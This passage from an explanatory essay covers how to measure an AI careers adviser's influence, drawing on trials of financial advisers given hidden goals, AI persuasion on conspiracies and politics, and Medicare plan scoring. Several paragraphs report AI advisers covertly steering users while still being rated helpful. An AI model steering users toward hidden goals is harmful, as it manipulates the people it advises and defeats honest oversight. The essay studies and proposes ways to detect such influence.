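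The neutral adviser also influenced people, who switched to the best financial option in 32% of cases after talking to it, compared with about 5% for the manipulative advisers. Sabour and colleagues could call the manipulative advisers' influence harmful because they knew the hidden goal and had decided in advance which option was best. A company testing a real careers adviser may know neither, since training can favour goals that nobody wrote down and the best job differs from person to person.

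### When advice changes the standard of judgement

Users can rate an adviser as helpful even when it is steering them. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants called the adviser with the hidden goal helpful and 79% said so of the one with tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The ratings therefore contained some information, and 13% and 29% of participants, respectively, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. But a company that saw only the 87% would probably consider it a good result. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people the AI had argued towards a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people it had argued away from one.

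People in these experiments may not have known they were being misled. Honest advice that changes what people count as a good result is a harder problem. The Medicare trial provides a rare measurement of this effect because the expert score only combined the estimated cost and official star rating, which both versions of the tool displayed. Any difference between the two groups' choices should therefore come from the expert's view of how much cost and rating each matter.

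Bundorf and colleagues inferred from people's choices how much extra they would pay for a plan with one more star. The figure was $740 with information alone and $257 lower, or $483, with the expert score. Suppose a plan with one more star costs $600 more. A buyer who valued the extra star at $740 would choose that plan and feel $140 better off. If she valued it at $483, she would choose the cheaper plan and feel $117 better off. She could be very satisfied either way, so her satisfaction wouldn't show which valuation served her better.

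The expert tool made people more satisfied with the process, but it had no clear effect on how conflicted they felt about the decision. A separate scale measured that conflict with questions about their confidence and their understanding of the risks.

The $257 may not reflect a change in people's values. The tool also marked three plans as recommended, and a buyer who picked one of those without thinking about stars would look, in the researchers' model, like someone who cared less about stars. Bundorf and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that people were unsure of their priorities and learned from the expert. Both explanations fit the choices, but they lead to different predictions about whether the apparent change in priorities would last until next year's enrolment.

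To estimate how much was at stake, the researchers also simulated choices for everyone they had invited, using the priorities of each of the three trial groups, and compared them with the expert's top plan. The three simulated choices and the expert's were the same for only 24% of people. Judged against the expert's choice, people would overpay by an average of $403 to $537, depending on whose priorities the simulation used. But that benchmark assumes the expert is right. Someone who pays more for a familiar insurer may be making a mistake, or may value something the expert's formula leaves out. Bundorf and colleagues say that without knowing people's true preferences, nobody can calculate how much the advice improved their welfare.

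The careers service could at least report satisfaction alongside measures that the adviser can't redefine, such as pay, hours and whether users got the job they named beforehand. It would still have to decide what to do when the measures conflict. If it judged outcomes by the job each user first named, it would count every change of mind as a loss, including those that good advice should produce.

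### Small effects and long exposure

A trial may also find that an adviser hardly influences anybody. The best test of slow, hidden influence so far comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

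Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into conversations designed to persuade them.

Many of the most striking results come from assigned conversations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. Those experiments measured how well AI persuades people who are already listening, while the eight-week trial also allowed for the possibility that the subject never comes up.

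That makes its result reassuring about general chatbots and economic policy, but less so about advisers. If the topic had come up for only one user in ten, the average of 0.034 would imply an effect of 0.34 on the people who heard the arguments, almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. People use a careers adviser to ask about their careers, so the subject comes up from the start.

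Whether influence builds up over time depends on how it fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose an adviser moves a user's opinion by 1 point each month, and 40% of each shift remains after a month. If the remainder keeps fading at the same rate, the total levels off at about 1.7 points. If the remainder is permanent, the total reaches 5.4 points with the twelfth conversation. After two conversations, the total is 1.4 points either way, so an eight-week trial could not distinguish the two cases. Real users might also tire of the arguments or grow to trust the adviser more.

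A small effect on opinions does not guarantee a small effect on behaviour, or the reverse. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour and argues that studies should check how closely these follow changes in attitude. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, arguing for a theory raised belief in it but had little effect on the mock social media posts people wrote, whereas arguing against one changed the posts a great deal. A careers trial could therefore miss what users went on to do if it asked only about their plans or stopped after two months.

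### After the adviser is released

Even a long trial with good measures covers only one version of an adviser and the people who responded to it. Suppose the service rewrites its recommendation and take-up rises from 60% to 70%. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) deals with policies that enlarge the group of compliers like this, so that the old LATE is no longer the effect that matters. If the straight lines from the earlier calculation are right, the 10 new compliers in every 100 users would gain only 5.8 points each, and the average for all 50 compliers would be 9.2 points. If the new wording appeals to a different kind of person, rather than to the next people along the same line, the calculation doesn't apply.

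The same difficulty arises sooner if the adviser learns during the trial. Its advice in the sixth month may differ from its advice in the first, and the estimate is an average over every version used in the trial.

Retraining on the adviser's own records can also hide better alternatives. Perdomo calls a forecaster "performatively stable" if no alternative in a given set does better on the data that its own forecasts produced. In the same example, the forecaster that hovers around 50% is stable. The event happens about half the time, so a forecast of 0% would get twice the current Brier penalty on those records, even though announcing 0% would nearly eliminate the penalty. A company that used old records to choose between versions would keep the worse forecaster. It might likewise keep an adviser whose advice had led users to behave as it predicts.

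Bundorf and colleagues raise two further concerns about giving advice on a large scale. A formula with one set of expert priorities pushes people with different tastes towards similar choices. Learning each person's priorities from what similar customers chose could address this, but it would also pass on those customers' mistakes as advice.

Advising many people can also change the market. Suppose the course trains bookkeepers in a region with 200 bookkeeping vacancies a year. In a trial with 100 advised users, 40 more people take the course and four more find work, which the local market can easily absorb. If the service then advises 10,000 people, 4,000 more take the course, and the same 10-point effect would require 400 extra jobs. Insurers could also respond, perhaps by designing plans that score well on a popular adviser's formula. The economist Robert Lucas warned more generally in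 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the change.

A randomised trial can still limit how large the average harm is likely to be. With 1,000 users in each group, the 95% interval for the careers service's intention-to-treat effect runs from about −0.4 to 8.4 points. Recommending the course is therefore unlikely to have lowered employment by more than about half a point over those six months, whatever the adviser's method. This limit doesn't depend on the exclusion restriction. It applies only to the average, so the recommendation could have kept some users out of work while helping a larger number find jobs.

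The service can also repeat the trial for each version, which is worthwhile because persuasiveness can depend on both the model and its instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect without that instruction. A company could therefore make a trial out of date by editing a few lines of the model's instructions.

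One practical arrangement is to withhold the advice permanently from a random 5% of users, and to withhold each new version from a fresh random sample. Comparing the permanent group with other users would measure effects that build up over years, and comparing the fresh samples would measure what the latest version adds. With 100,000 users, the permanent comparison would measure the effect on job rates to within about 1.4 points. It would miss changes the adviser causes in the wider market, because those affect both groups, so the service would also need to introduce the adviser in some regions before others. The comparison would work only while the 5% had no similar adviser, which becomes harder to arrange as more people use AI.
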